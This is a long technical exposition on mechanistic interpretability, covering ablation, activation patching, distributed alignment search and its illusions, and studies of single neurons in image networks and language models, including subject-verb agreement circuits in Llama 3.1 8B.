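Researchers usually replace a part's activation with zero or with its average. Zero can be a bad choice for a neuron whose activation is normally around 5, because later layers then receive input unlike any they received in training. But Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that setting units in image classifiers to their averages did more damage than setting them to zero. One possible reason is that a ReLU unit's activation is often exactly zero but may rarely equal its average.

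An interchange intervention, which many researchers call activation patching, replaces a neuron's activation on one input with its activation on another. For example, a researcher runs the network on a French sentence, the source input, and saves the neuron's activation. She then runs the network on a German sentence, the base input, and inserts the saved activation. If the neuron encodes which language the text is in, the model should start to predict French words.

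Ablation and interchange can give different results for the same neuron. Suppose two neurons are active on French text and inactive on German text, and later layers combine them in one of four ways to decide whether the text is French.

| How later layers decide that the text is French | Ablating neuron 1 on French text | Copying neuron 1 from French into German text |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 is active | Decision changes | Decision changes |
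| Either neuron is active | No effect | Decision changes |
| Both neurons are active | Decision changes | No effect |
| They use neither neuron | No effect | No effect |

In this example, ablation tests whether neuron 1 is necessary for the decision "French", and the swap tests whether it is sufficient. Both results depend on what the rest of the network is doing. If either neuron 1 or neuron 2 is enough for the decision, neuron 1 is unnecessary only because neuron 2 is still there. The direction of the swap also matters, since copying neuron 1's activation from German text into French text would then have no effect. Another way to test sufficiency is to keep the part being tested and ablate everything else in the layer.

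### When later layers make up for the loss

A part can also look useless because later layers compensate for its removal. Suppose one part adds 0.8 to the right answer's score, and a later part brings the total up to 1, normally by adding 0.2. If a researcher removes the first part, the later part adds 1 and the total stays the same. If she also holds the later part at 0.2, the total falls to 0.2, revealing the first part's contribution of 0.8.

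Real language models do something similar. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* cites 2024 work by Rushing and Nanda, who ablated attention heads, the separate units that make up a layer's attention. Later components partly compensated for the loss, and the amount of this "self-repair" varied from input to input. An ablation therefore measures both what the removed part did and how the rest of the network responds to losing it.

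Compensation differs from plain redundancy, in which the backup was doing the same job all along. Removing parts in groups helps to detect redundancy, because if either of two neurons can do the whole job, removing only one does no damage. *Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) describes a finding that removing two neurons together often did more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

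Ablation can also exaggerate a part's importance. When researchers briefly silence a song area in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing suffers at once, but when they destroy the area, the singing recovers. Suddenly silencing the area disrupts other circuits that depend on its input, even though those circuits can adapt to losing it.

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single neuron in a language model predates transformers. Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever found it in a network they trained on 82 million Amazon product reviews (*Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, 2017). The network read each review one byte (roughly one character) at a time and learned to predict the next byte, without labels for whether the review was positive. It was an LSTM, a type of network that updates a running state as it reads, with a single layer of 4,096 units.

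The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict a text's sentiment from the layer's final state. On IMDB, a set of long film reviews, a threshold on one unit alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that this unit held almost all the information the network retained about sentiment.

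They also intervened on the unit. When they held it at 1 while the network generated text, the network wrote positive reviews, such as one that began "Best hammock ever!" When they held it at −1, every review they sampled contained negative sentences, though some also contained positive ones. They suggest that the positive sentences may reflect the training data, which had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

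Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, repeated the classification with the unit deleted from the classifier's inputs. They trained a new classifier for each version and tested it on IMDB and three sets of shorter texts: SST and MR (sentences about films) and CR (product reviews).

| Classifier's inputs | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
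| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Only the sentiment neuron | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the sentiment neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, and on SST it raised accuracy slightly. Whether the neuron holds almost all the information also depends on the dataset. On the three sets of shorter texts, the neuron alone scored about three points lower than the full layer, which on SST means 39% more mistakes. Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on SST, each using 100 randomly chosen units, and most did better than the sentiment neuron alone.

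These results are compatible with Radford and colleagues' measurements, because one unit can carry a lot of information about sentiment while thousands of others carry the same information in weaker or more scattered form. That unit alone was nearly enough for the classifier, but the classifier didn't need it.

However, the deletion experiment doesn't show whether the language model depends on the unit. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the unit's value from the classifier's input but left the unit in place while the LSTM read the text. In an LSTM, each unit's activity influences the others at the next step, so the other 4,095 units may have got some of their information about sentiment from the sentiment neuron. The classifier could also learn to rely on other units after the deletion, whereas a trained language model that loses a unit can't relearn anything.

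The experiment with generated text is better evidence that the language model uses the unit, because Radford and colleagues changed the unit inside the model. But it tests whether the unit can influence the sentiment of the text, not whether the model depends on the unit. Testing that would require ablating the unit inside the model and measuring how much worse the model predicts opinionated text, which neither study reports.

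The exact concept the unit matches is also unclear. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment because their plots show it rising and falling within a review. Donnelly and Roegiest found that the layer's final state depends heavily on the last words. When they added "Wonderful" to the end of each SST sentence, the accuracy of a classifier using the whole layer fell from 91.8% to 52.2%. On IMDB, adding one word lowered accuracy by about one point, but adding ten lowered it to 50.3%. If the unit behaves like the whole layer, "the tone of the text just read" describes it better than "the reviewer's opinion".

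### Do selective units matter more?

Morcos and colleagues asked the question about whole networks instead of one famous unit. They measured how selective each unit in several image classifiers was for a single class of images, such as cats:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. They then ablated each unit and measured how much the network's overall performance fell.

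Removing selective units did not consistently do the most damage, as it should have if the networks relied mainly on them. In a small network that classified handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, it was −0.43, so removing selective units did less damage on average. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was none in later layers. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, removing selective units again did no more damage than removing others.

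Morcos and colleagues found that removing units harmed the performance of networks that had memorised randomly assigned labels more than that of networks trained on the real labels. They concluded that networks that generalise well rely less on individual units, and that studying highly selective units may be misleading. They left open whether this applies to concepts such as wheels or snow, when these are not among the classes a network has to name.

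Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, agreed about overall accuracy but thought it was the wrong measure. They used AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of places. Removing one unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. With 365 equally common classes, even a 50-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points.

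In the last convolutional layer, more than half of the units each lowered accuracy by over 10 points on at least one class when ablated. Some of these drops could be due to chance, because the researchers took the largest of 365 results for each unit. Zhou and colleagues therefore rotated the layer's axes at random and ablated the resulting directions. The largest drops were smaller, so the units did specialise more than arbitrary directions. *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks* (2018) gives a correlation of only about 0.22 in absolute value between a unit's selectivity and its largest drop on any class. Some highly selective units were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

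The effects are larger for groups of units. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, another network trained to recognise places. They ranked the units by how much removing each one reduced accuracy at recognising ski resorts in the training images, then tested the ranking on other images. The middle column gives accuracy at telling ski resorts from other places, where guessing would score 50%.

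| Units left in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The 20 units were therefore necessary and nearly sufficient for recognising ski resorts. The pattern held across the other classes. On average, removing a class's 20 most important units lowered accuracy to 53.0%, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. The four most important units for ski resorts responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees, which suggests that the network recognises a ski resort by recognising its parts.

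These units can't be specific to one class. With 20 units for each of 365 classes and only 512 units in total, the average unit must be among the top 20 for about 14 classes. The units that best matched a human concept tended to be important for many classes. "Ski resort" is therefore a pattern over several units in this layer, while "snow" may have a neural analog. A snow detector that helps with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos has low class selectivity even if it responds only to snow, which helps explain why Morcos and colleagues' measure missed such units.

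Freiesleben is unconvinced by the ablation results. He notes that removing a single unit usually has a fairly small effect even on the worst-affected class, and infers that removing all 37 of ResNet's airplane units would probably have only a minor effect on recognising airplanes. That inference is risky, because removing a group of units can have a much larger effect than single removals suggest. But his broader complaint is still partly justified. The researchers chose the 20 ski resort units for their importance, not for matching a concept, so their experiment doesn't show what would happen if every unit labelled "snow" were removed.

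Networks that generate images allow a more direct test. Bau and colleagues removed 20 units that matched trees from a network that generates pictures of churches. More than half of the tree pixels disappeared, other objects stayed in place, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. When they turned on 20 units that matched doors, doors appeared in plausible places, such as where a window had been, but not in the sky. The units therefore affect whether the object they match appears in the image, while other parts of the network determine where a door can appear.

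Later work moved from removing selective units to preventing networks from learning them. Ablation can only show what happens when a network loses a unit that it learned to rely on. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed the quantity that training minimises to

$$\text{loss} = \text{classification error} - \alpha\,\mu_{SI}$$

where $\mu_{SI}$ is the average class selectivity of the network's units. A negative $\alpha$ penalises selectivity, and a positive one rewards it. In one network, discouraging selectivity raised test accuracy by more than 2%. In another, they cut selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without affecting accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 at a cost of only about 2%. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. They also checked whether the networks had simply moved their selectivity from single units to other directions, and found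 that it had fallen there too.

Networks can therefore classify images well with very little class selectivity. This doesn't contradict Zhou and colleagues, because a network that could have learned to classify without selective units may still rely on the ones it has. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) suggests that selectivity also helps networks learn early in training. The dispute about classes is largely settled. Selective units often matter for particular classes, but selectivity is a poor guide to a unit's overall importance, and networks don't need much of it. These selectivity experiments don't show whether networks could also do without units for concepts like snow.

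### Matching an algorithm's variables

Ablation can show that a network uses a part without showing what the part stands for. Causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a complicated one, gives a stricter test. A researcher writes an algorithm with named variables and proposes which part of the network corresponds to each variable. A part matches its variable if replacing the value of each with the value it takes on another input changes the network's output and the algorithm's output in the same way.

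Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, state the full condition as

$$\tau(\mathcal L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)) = \mathcal H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$ and every intervention that sets the network's parts $I$ to the values $i$. $\mathcal L$ is the network, $\mathcal H$ is the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the algorithm's. In words, changing the network and then translating the result should give the same answer as translating first and then changing the algorithm.

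Real networks rarely pass this test perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps for which the network and the algorithm agree. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) explains that a perfect score for all variables means every possible intervention has the same effect in the network as in the algorithm.

An algorithm's variables may not line up with neurons. Suppose a network takes two inputs, $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1, and outputs $2a + b$. Its middle layer has two neurons:

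$$h_1 = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt2}, \qquad h_2 = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt2}$$

Let the base be $a = 1$, $b = 0$ and the source be $a = 0$, $b = 1$. Swapping only the variable $a$ should give $a = 0$, $b = 0$ and an output of 0. The table shows the results of swapping different parts of the layer.

| What comes from the source | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Resulting $a$ | Resulting $b$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
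| Neuron 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The direction $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Swapping neuron 1 changes nothing because it has the same activation for both inputs. Swapping neuron 2 changes both variables. Changing only $a$ requires swapping the layer's component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$, which always equals $a$. The component along $(1, -1)/\sqrt2$, which equals $b$, does not change.

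Matching $a$ to either neuron gives the right output for only four of the 16 pairs of base and source inputs. In those four, the base and source are the same input, so the swap does nothing. Matching $a$ to the rotated direction gives the right output for all 16 pairs. A researcher who tested only individual neurons would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't represent $a$.

Geiger and colleagues give a similar example in which a network computes "a and b" from a layer rotated by 20 degrees. The network answers correctly on all four inputs, but it fails when its first neuron's value is replaced with the value from another input. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 1), the swap changes the algorithm's answer to "true" but raises the network's score only to −0.26, below the zero needed for "true". Correct answers on ordinary inputs therefore don't show that a proposed match is right.

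### Searching for the right axes

Their method, distributed alignment search (DAS), looks for such directions automatically. It multiplies the layer's activation vector by a rotation matrix $R$, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those from the source, and rotates back. The rest of the network then computes the output. DAS compares this output with what the algorithm would produce after the corresponding swap, and adjusts $R$ by gradient descent to reduce the differences while keeping the network's weights fixed.

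Earlier methods matched each variable to a separate set of neurons. Geiger and colleagues call this approach localist and note that it requires searching through a very large number of possible sets. DAS avoids that search and lets one neuron contribute to several variables, but the researcher still has to choose how many dimensions each variable gets. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), which applied DAS to the language model Alpaca, introduced a version that learns this number.

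In their main test, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to decide, given four items $w$, $x$, $y$ and $z$, whether $w = x$ has the same truth value as $y = z$. The answer is yes for (cat, cat, dog, dog), where both pairs match, and for (cat, dog, fox, hen), where neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. DAS found directions for these two intermediate results with 100% interchange intervention accuracy, and it did at least as well as the best set of neurons that a brute-force search found.

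They also got a perfect score on a language task, in which a language model had to judge whether one sentence implied another when the two differed by a single word. DAS found a match for the variable "the first word implies the second", as "dog" implies "mammal". But the matching part could be split into one representation of each word, so it held the information needed to work out the implication without representing the implication itself. In the equality task, the researchers could not break the intermediate results down into the separate items. A perfect score therefore doesn't always identify the concept that a part represents, and it helps to test whether the part has simpler components.

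### Swaps that work through an unused path

In 2023, Makelov and others argued that searching for a direction that matches a concept can give a misleading result. The direction may combine a component that tracks the concept but doesn't affect the output with one that can affect the output but is normally inactive. Swapping activity along this direction then changes the output as expected, even though the network doesn't normally use the direction for the concept.

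Suppose a network's output is $r + 2v$, where $r$ equals the concept $a$ and bypasses the layer under study. The layer contains two neurons, $u$ and $v$. Neuron $u$ equals $a$, but the rest of the network doesn't use it. Neuron $v$ would affect the output if it were nonzero, but it is 0 on every ordinary input. The layer therefore contributes nothing to the output on ordinary inputs.

A base with $a = 1$ has $(u, v) = (1, 0)$, and a source with $a = 0$ has $(u, v) = (0, 0)$. Replacing the base's component along $(1, 1)/\sqrt2$ with the source's gives $(0.5, -0.5)$ and an output of 0. The reverse swap gives $(0.5, 0.5)$ and an output of 1. Both outputs are what swapping $a$ should produce, so the direction has perfect interchange accuracy even though the layer does nothing.

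Other interventions reveal the problem in this example. Setting both neurons to zero doesn't change the output, and neither does swapping the whole layer, because $v$ is 0 in both the base and the source. The swap along the diagonal changes the output only because it pushes $v$ to values it never takes on ordinary inputs. In a real network, researchers can check whether ablating or swapping the whole layer has no effect, and whether the narrower swap produces activations that ordinary inputs don't. However, ablating a useful layer can also look harmless if other parts of the network compensate for it.

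Wu and others, including some of the researchers behind DAS, replied that Makelov's definition of an illusion is too broad because it also rules out explanations that seem good. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and his colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Their objection to the definition is reasonable. In almost any layer, some of the variation has no effect on later layers, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes DAS as setting aside a separate subspace for activity that has no effect on behaviour. A learned direction could easily include a little of that activity even when the network does use the concept. An inactive component is therefore not enough reason to dismiss a direction, but a direction whose effect depends on abnormal activations is poor evidence of how the network usually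 works.

### Maps that can match anything

DAS uses rotations, which may miss a concept whose representation is curved or more complicated. More flexible maps could capture it, but if the map is unrestricted, the test becomes nearly uninformative. Sutter and others showed in 2025 that, under fairly weak assumptions, one can match almost any network to any algorithm if the map from activations to variables can be any nonlinear function.

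To see how a map can do this, consider a network that says whether a number from 0 to 99 is odd, and suppose one of its layers has a different activation vector for each number. Someone proposes that the network uses this strange algorithm:

1. Set $V$ to 1 if the number is above 49, and to 0 otherwise.
2. Set $W$ to 1 if exactly one of these is true: the number is odd, or $V$ is 1.
3. Answer "odd" if exactly one of $V$ and $W$ is 1.

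The algorithm always gives the right answer, but there is no reason to think the network compares anything with 49. A lookup table can still make the match perfect. Each of the four combinations of $V$ and $W$ has 25 numbers, so the table can label each activation vector with its $V$, its $W$ and a position from 1 to 25.

If the base is 7 and the source is 60, the swap replaces the $V$ of 7 with the $V$ of 60. The number 7 is the fourth number with $V = 0$ and $W = 1$, and 60 has $V = 1$. The swap therefore gives $V = 1$, $W = 1$ and position 4, which the table maps to the activation vector for 56. The network then answers "even", as the algorithm does when $V$ and $W$ are both 1. The same procedure works for every pair of numbers, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. It works because the comparison with 49 is in the table rather than the network.

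One reply is to test the map on inputs not used to build it. A lookup table for the numbers 0 to 99 has no entry for 100, so it would fail. But a flexible map could learn the rule "above 49" and apply it correctly to new activation vectors, as long as the layer still encodes the number's size. Testing on new inputs therefore rules out memorisation, but not a map that computes the variable by itself.

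The other reply is to restrict the map. Linear maps are a natural choice, because a neuron in the next layer also starts by taking a weighted sum of the activations. The next layer can therefore read a concept in one step if it lies along a direction, whereas later layers may be unable to recover a concept that requires a large nonlinear function. This is a good reason to treat linear matches as more informative, but it doesn't prove that networks represent every concept linearly. A strict limit on the map helps researchers avoid finding concepts that only the map computes, but it may also make them miss concepts that the network uses.

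The claim must therefore specify how simple the map is. If any map is allowed, we learn very little from being told that a layer represents $V$. Finding that swapping one particular direction has the same effect as swapping $V$ is informative because it could easily have been false. Researchers should also try the same kind of map on a network with random weights, or with an algorithm they know to be wrong, to see how well it does when there is nothing to find. The most restrictive kind of map selects a single neuron. Choosing one neuron out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits of information, so the map can do almost none of the computation itself.

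## What has been found in individual neurons of artificial networks

Researchers have found neurons that match concepts in image networks, recurrent networks and transformers. It is less clear how common they are, because many early studies presented striking examples without counting the neurons that matched nothing. Most work from before 2025 is also now of historical interest, since it concerns image classifiers and language models much smaller than current ones. Barez and colleagues cite predecessors of the sentiment neuron from 2015 and 2016, when researchers inspected the neurons of recurrent networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets, negation or line length.

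### Curves, cats and cars

The curve detectors in InceptionV1, a classifier from 2014, are probably the best-studied neurons in any image network. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues describe a family of units in an early layer that each respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at one orientation. They give seven arguments that these units detect curves.

Four of the arguments concern what makes a unit fire. Images generated to activate a unit as strongly as possible contained curves. The photographs that activated it most showed curves at the expected angle, and those that activated it moderately tended to show less perfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle. Drawings of curves activated it only near its preferred angle, and it did not respond strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. As the researchers rotated a photograph, the unit gradually stopped firing and the unit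 for the next orientation started.

The other three arguments come from the weights. The unit gets most of its input from simpler line and curve detectors, through positive weights laid out in the shape of the curve. Later units that detect circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature use its output. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve detector by hand, following the algorithm they thought they had found, and this detector behaved much like the original.

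This is far better evidence than a list of top-activating examples, because it covers moderate activations as well as strong ones and shows how the network uses the unit. It doesn't include figures for precision or recall, and Olah and his colleagues concede that a unit might have some rare second trigger. *Curve Detectors*, a follow-up article, describes a search for one. The researchers rewarded their image generator for producing varied pictures, but it produced only curves. A single unit can be the neural analog of "curve at this angle", but it takes a family of units to represent curves in general.

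Another InceptionV1 neuron, 4e:55, responds to cats' faces, the fronts of cars and cats' legs. The generated images suggest that it responds separately to eyes and whiskers, to furry legs and to shiny car fronts, rather than to some subtle property they share. Neurons like this make weights hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them has to represent 25 relations between concepts.

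Olah and his colleagues say thousands of hours of study convinced them that the typical neuron, or in some cases another direction (a combination of neurons), is understandable. This is an expert judgement, not a count, and the qualification about other directions is important because it means the understandable unit is not always a single neuron. In 2018, Fong and Vedaldi examined this more systematically with Net2Vec, a method that learns which combination of a layer's filters (its units) best picks out a concept. They found that most concepts needed several filters and that a filter often helped to encode several concepts.

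Goh and others reported in 2021 that one neuron in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions, responded to photographs of spiders, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The Halle Berry cell similarly responded to both pictures and a name. The CLIP neuron also resembles cells in the human brain in that it responded to things that are associated but not the same, in this case spiders and Spider-Man.

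### How many neurons in a language model have a short description

OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) was the first study to cover every neuron in a fairly large language model. GPT-4 wrote a description of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, but most of the descriptions predicted the neurons' activations badly. Only 5,203 (1.7%) accounted for more than half the variance in their neuron's activation, and OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 (about 0.3%) scored at least 0.8.

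A low score doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic, since GPT-4 may have missed the pattern. Its descriptions were worse than those people wrote, and scores rose when GPT-4 could revise its descriptions or when a stronger model wrote them. The true share of neurons with a simple meaning might therefore be higher than 1.7%. It might also be lower, since Huang and colleagues showed that even the best-scoring descriptions were often wrong about what made the neuron fire. When they intervened on the neurons, the descriptions had "little to no causal efficacy". The method also worked less well on larger models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, which suggests that neurons in later layers may be harder to explain.

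Sparse probing starts from the concept instead. A researcher trains a classifier to detect a concept from a layer's activations but allows it to use only $k$ neurons. With $k = 1$, the researcher tests whether one neuron is enough to detect the concept, and increasing $k$ shows how much each additional neuron improves detection.

A few neurons together can identify a concept much more precisely than one can, even if all of them are polysemantic. Suppose a concept occurs in one token out of 1,000, and each of three neurons fires every time it occurs but also on 2% of other tokens. If a researcher uses one neuron as the detector, its precision is under 5%. If she requires all three to fire, and their false alarms are independent, the detector wrongly flags only about eight in a million of the other tokens, and precision rises to 99%.

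In 2023, Gurnee and others tested how many neurons are needed to read a concept, using more than 100 concepts and seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers, many concepts needed combinations of neurons. Middle layers seemed to have dedicated neurons for broad properties of the context, such as the language of the text. On average, concepts needed fewer neurons in larger models, though some concepts did not follow this trend. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) draws on this work for the general point that a few neurons are often enough to read a concept.

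If a neuron matched a concept because the concept was important for predicting text, we might expect the same neuron to appear in similar models. Gurnee and others tested this in 2024 by comparing GPT-2 models that differed only in their random starting point. They looked for neurons in different models that were active on the same tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts, though these tended to have clear meanings. The other neurons' concepts may still recur in different mixtures, as they did in the toy networks. The result is therefore evidence that most neurons are not the natural units of a language model, but not that the models lack common units.

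### Subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B

By 2025, most researchers who traced how a language model produced an answer had switched from neurons to dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that this switch was premature, partly because researchers had been looking at the wrong numbers.

The main test is subject-verb agreement. Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's 8-billion-parameter language model, is given the beginning of a sentence and has to continue with a verb that agrees with the subject, such as "are" after "The parents" or "is" after "The parent". In harder versions, a distracting noun comes between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars" or "The athlete that the managers like". Each of the task's four versions has 300 pairs of sentences for finding the relevant neurons and 40 other pairs for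 testing them.

The researchers measure performance by the model's score for the right verb minus its score for the same verb in the wrong number. They then look for a circuit, a small set of parts that is responsible for this difference. Let $m(M)$ be the difference in the whole model, $m(C)$ the difference when every candidate part outside the circuit is held at its average activation, $m(\overline{C})$ the difference when the parts inside the circuit are held at their averages, and $m(\varnothing)$ the difference when all candidate parts are. Averaged over the test sentences, the two measures are

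$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Faithfulness measures whether the circuit is sufficient for the task, and a perfect circuit scores 1. Completeness measures whether anything outside the circuit can also perform the task, so a perfect circuit scores 0. Suppose the difference is 4 in the whole model and 0.5 with all candidate parts ablated. If it is 3.8 with only the circuit working, faithfulness is 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If it is 0.7 with only the circuit ablated, completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06.

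Circuit size depended heavily on which parts of the model were treated as neurons. Each MLP in this model has 14,336 hidden units and an output vector with 4,096 coordinates. In earlier comparisons, researchers had mostly used the output coordinates as the neurons and found that they made poor circuits. Arora and colleagues used the hidden units instead and reached the same scores with circuits about 100 times smaller.

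The proposed explanation for this is that the hidden layer has a privileged basis, which the output vector lacks. In a further analysis consistent with this explanation, a few hidden units had very large effects on the choice of verb. When a few units have most of the effect, a small circuit can include nearly all of it. These units were spread through the whole depth of the model, while the important coordinates of the output vectors were concentrated in the last two layers.

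### Finding the neurons that matter

Ablating several hundred thousand neurons one at a time would take too long, so researchers use gradients to estimate each neuron's effect on the score. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when the neuron's activation changes slightly. Multiplying it by the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences of a pair gives a rough estimate of the neuron's effect.

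The estimate is rough because networks are not linear, so the slope changes between the two activations. The usual remedy, Integrated Gradients, averages the slope over several steps between them. Arora and colleagues used ten steps, which requires ten backward passes through the network. With this method, circuits made of hidden neurons still had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of dictionary features.

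Switching to another method, RelP, closed the gap with only one backward pass. RelP holds the nonlinear part of each operation at its current value and treats the rest as linear. For example, Llama's MLPs use the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(x) = x\,\sigma(x)$, where $\sigma(x)$ is a number between 0 and 1. At $x = 2$, $\sigma(x)$ is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. The true slope there is 1.09, and multiplying it by 2 gives 2.18, which is more than the output. RelP uses 0.88 as the slope instead, so the product equals the output.

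Llama's MLPs also multiply pairs of quantities, and multiplying each quantity by its slope would count the product twice. For 3 and 4, the product is 12, but the contributions would be $3 \times 4$ and $4 \times 3$, which add up to 24. RelP therefore halves the slope at each multiplication. With these rules, the contributions at each layer add up to the same total. The researchers used RelP only to select the neurons and ran all the final tests on the unmodified model.

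With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons came close to perfect faithfulness and completeness. This was roughly as small as the circuits made of dictionary features, even though those circuits could also include the autoencoder's leftover error. The model has about 459,000 hidden neurons, and the researchers count each one separately at every word position, so 200 is a tiny fraction of the candidates. The result also held when they selected neurons using single sentences instead of matched pairs. In two models from Google's Gemma 2 family, hidden units again gave much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and were competitive with dictionary features.

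Some of the neurons seem to match grammatical concepts well. One in layer 17 responds to plural nouns in several languages, including English acronyms such as "EVs" and the plural of a Russian word for "deep blue". This neuron matters most at the subject and the word after it. Other neurons, in the last few layers, matter at the word just before the verb, where the model has to choose between forms such as "has" and "have". Many of the automatic descriptions are much less helpful. One description of a layer 19 neuron that responds to plural subjects mentions the Portuguese word "podem" ("they can").

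### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also studied the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" in the version of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta trained to follow instructions. A model could reach the answer "Austin" in two steps, first working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. Researchers had already traced these steps in another model using dictionary features, and Arora and colleagues wanted to see whether the steps could also be traced using neurons.

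Their method picked out 257 neurons with large effects on the answer, after they had excluded 12 that were active on every dataset. They then chose 23 by hand for their meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups.

| Group | Neurons | What their descriptions mention |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | 6 | The concept in English or in several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| State | 6 | The concept in English or in several languages; statehood |
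| Dallas | 2 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
| Texas | 2 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | Capitals |
| Say Austin | 3 | Among other things, words ending in "un" |

To test the groups, the researchers multiplied the activations in one group by a number between −4 and 4 and looked at the model's answer. Every group except "state" could change the top answer, and the changes fitted the groups' supposed roles. For instance, when they suppressed the two Texas neurons, the model named the capital of a different state. We should expect this if the model reaches its answer by way of Texas and the two neurons carry that step.

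One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a large effect by itself. Across 50 questions of this kind, the researchers multiplied its activation by values from 0 to 2. In most cases they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is good evidence that the neuron is a neural analog of "the answer should be a capital". However, all 50 questions were about American states, so we don't know whether it does the same for France and Paris, or what else it does.

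The case study is weaker evidence than the grammar test. The researchers selected 23 of 257 neurons because their descriptions were suitable, but the other 234 also had large effects on the answer. The researchers also chose which multiplier to report for each group. Multiplying an activation by −4 can push it outside its normal range, which may make the neuron look more influential than it usually is, as with the misleading directions that Makelov and others described.

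### Small sets of neurons rather than one neuron per concept

These results fit the view that a concept usually corresponds to a small set of neurons better than the view that it corresponds to a single neuron.

The number of neurons is one reason. Choosing between "is" and "are" requires knowing only whether the subject is singular or plural, yet the circuit has about 200 parts. Some of them do different jobs, such as detecting the subject's number, carrying it past the misleading noun and promoting the right form of the verb. But several neurons seem to respond to plural nouns or subjects, and removing one of them would leave the others. In the Dallas example, the smallest groups have two neurons, and neither neuron in the "Dallas" group has a description mainly about Dallas.

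Finding a small circuit also doesn't show that each of its neurons has only one meaning. The grammar test contains only short sentences about secretaries, athletes and the like, so a neuron that responded to both plural subjects and recipes would seem to respond only to plural subjects. If every task needed 200 neurons of its own, the model would have enough for only about 2,300 tasks. Language models can do many more things than that, so most neurons probably contribute to many tasks. Some of these neurons may still have only one meaning, since many tasks involve plurals.

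Arora and colleagues had a model add every pair of numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for neurons whose effect on the answer depended on the sum's last digit. For each of the ten digits, they found at least one neuron whose effect separated sums ending in that digit from the others with an AUC of at least 0.9 (or at most 0.1, which is equally informative). One neuron separated sums ending in 2 almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998 and an average effect close to zero on all other sums. As a check, they repeated the search using remainders that shouldn't matter in decimal addition, such as remainders after division by 3, and found no comparable neurons.

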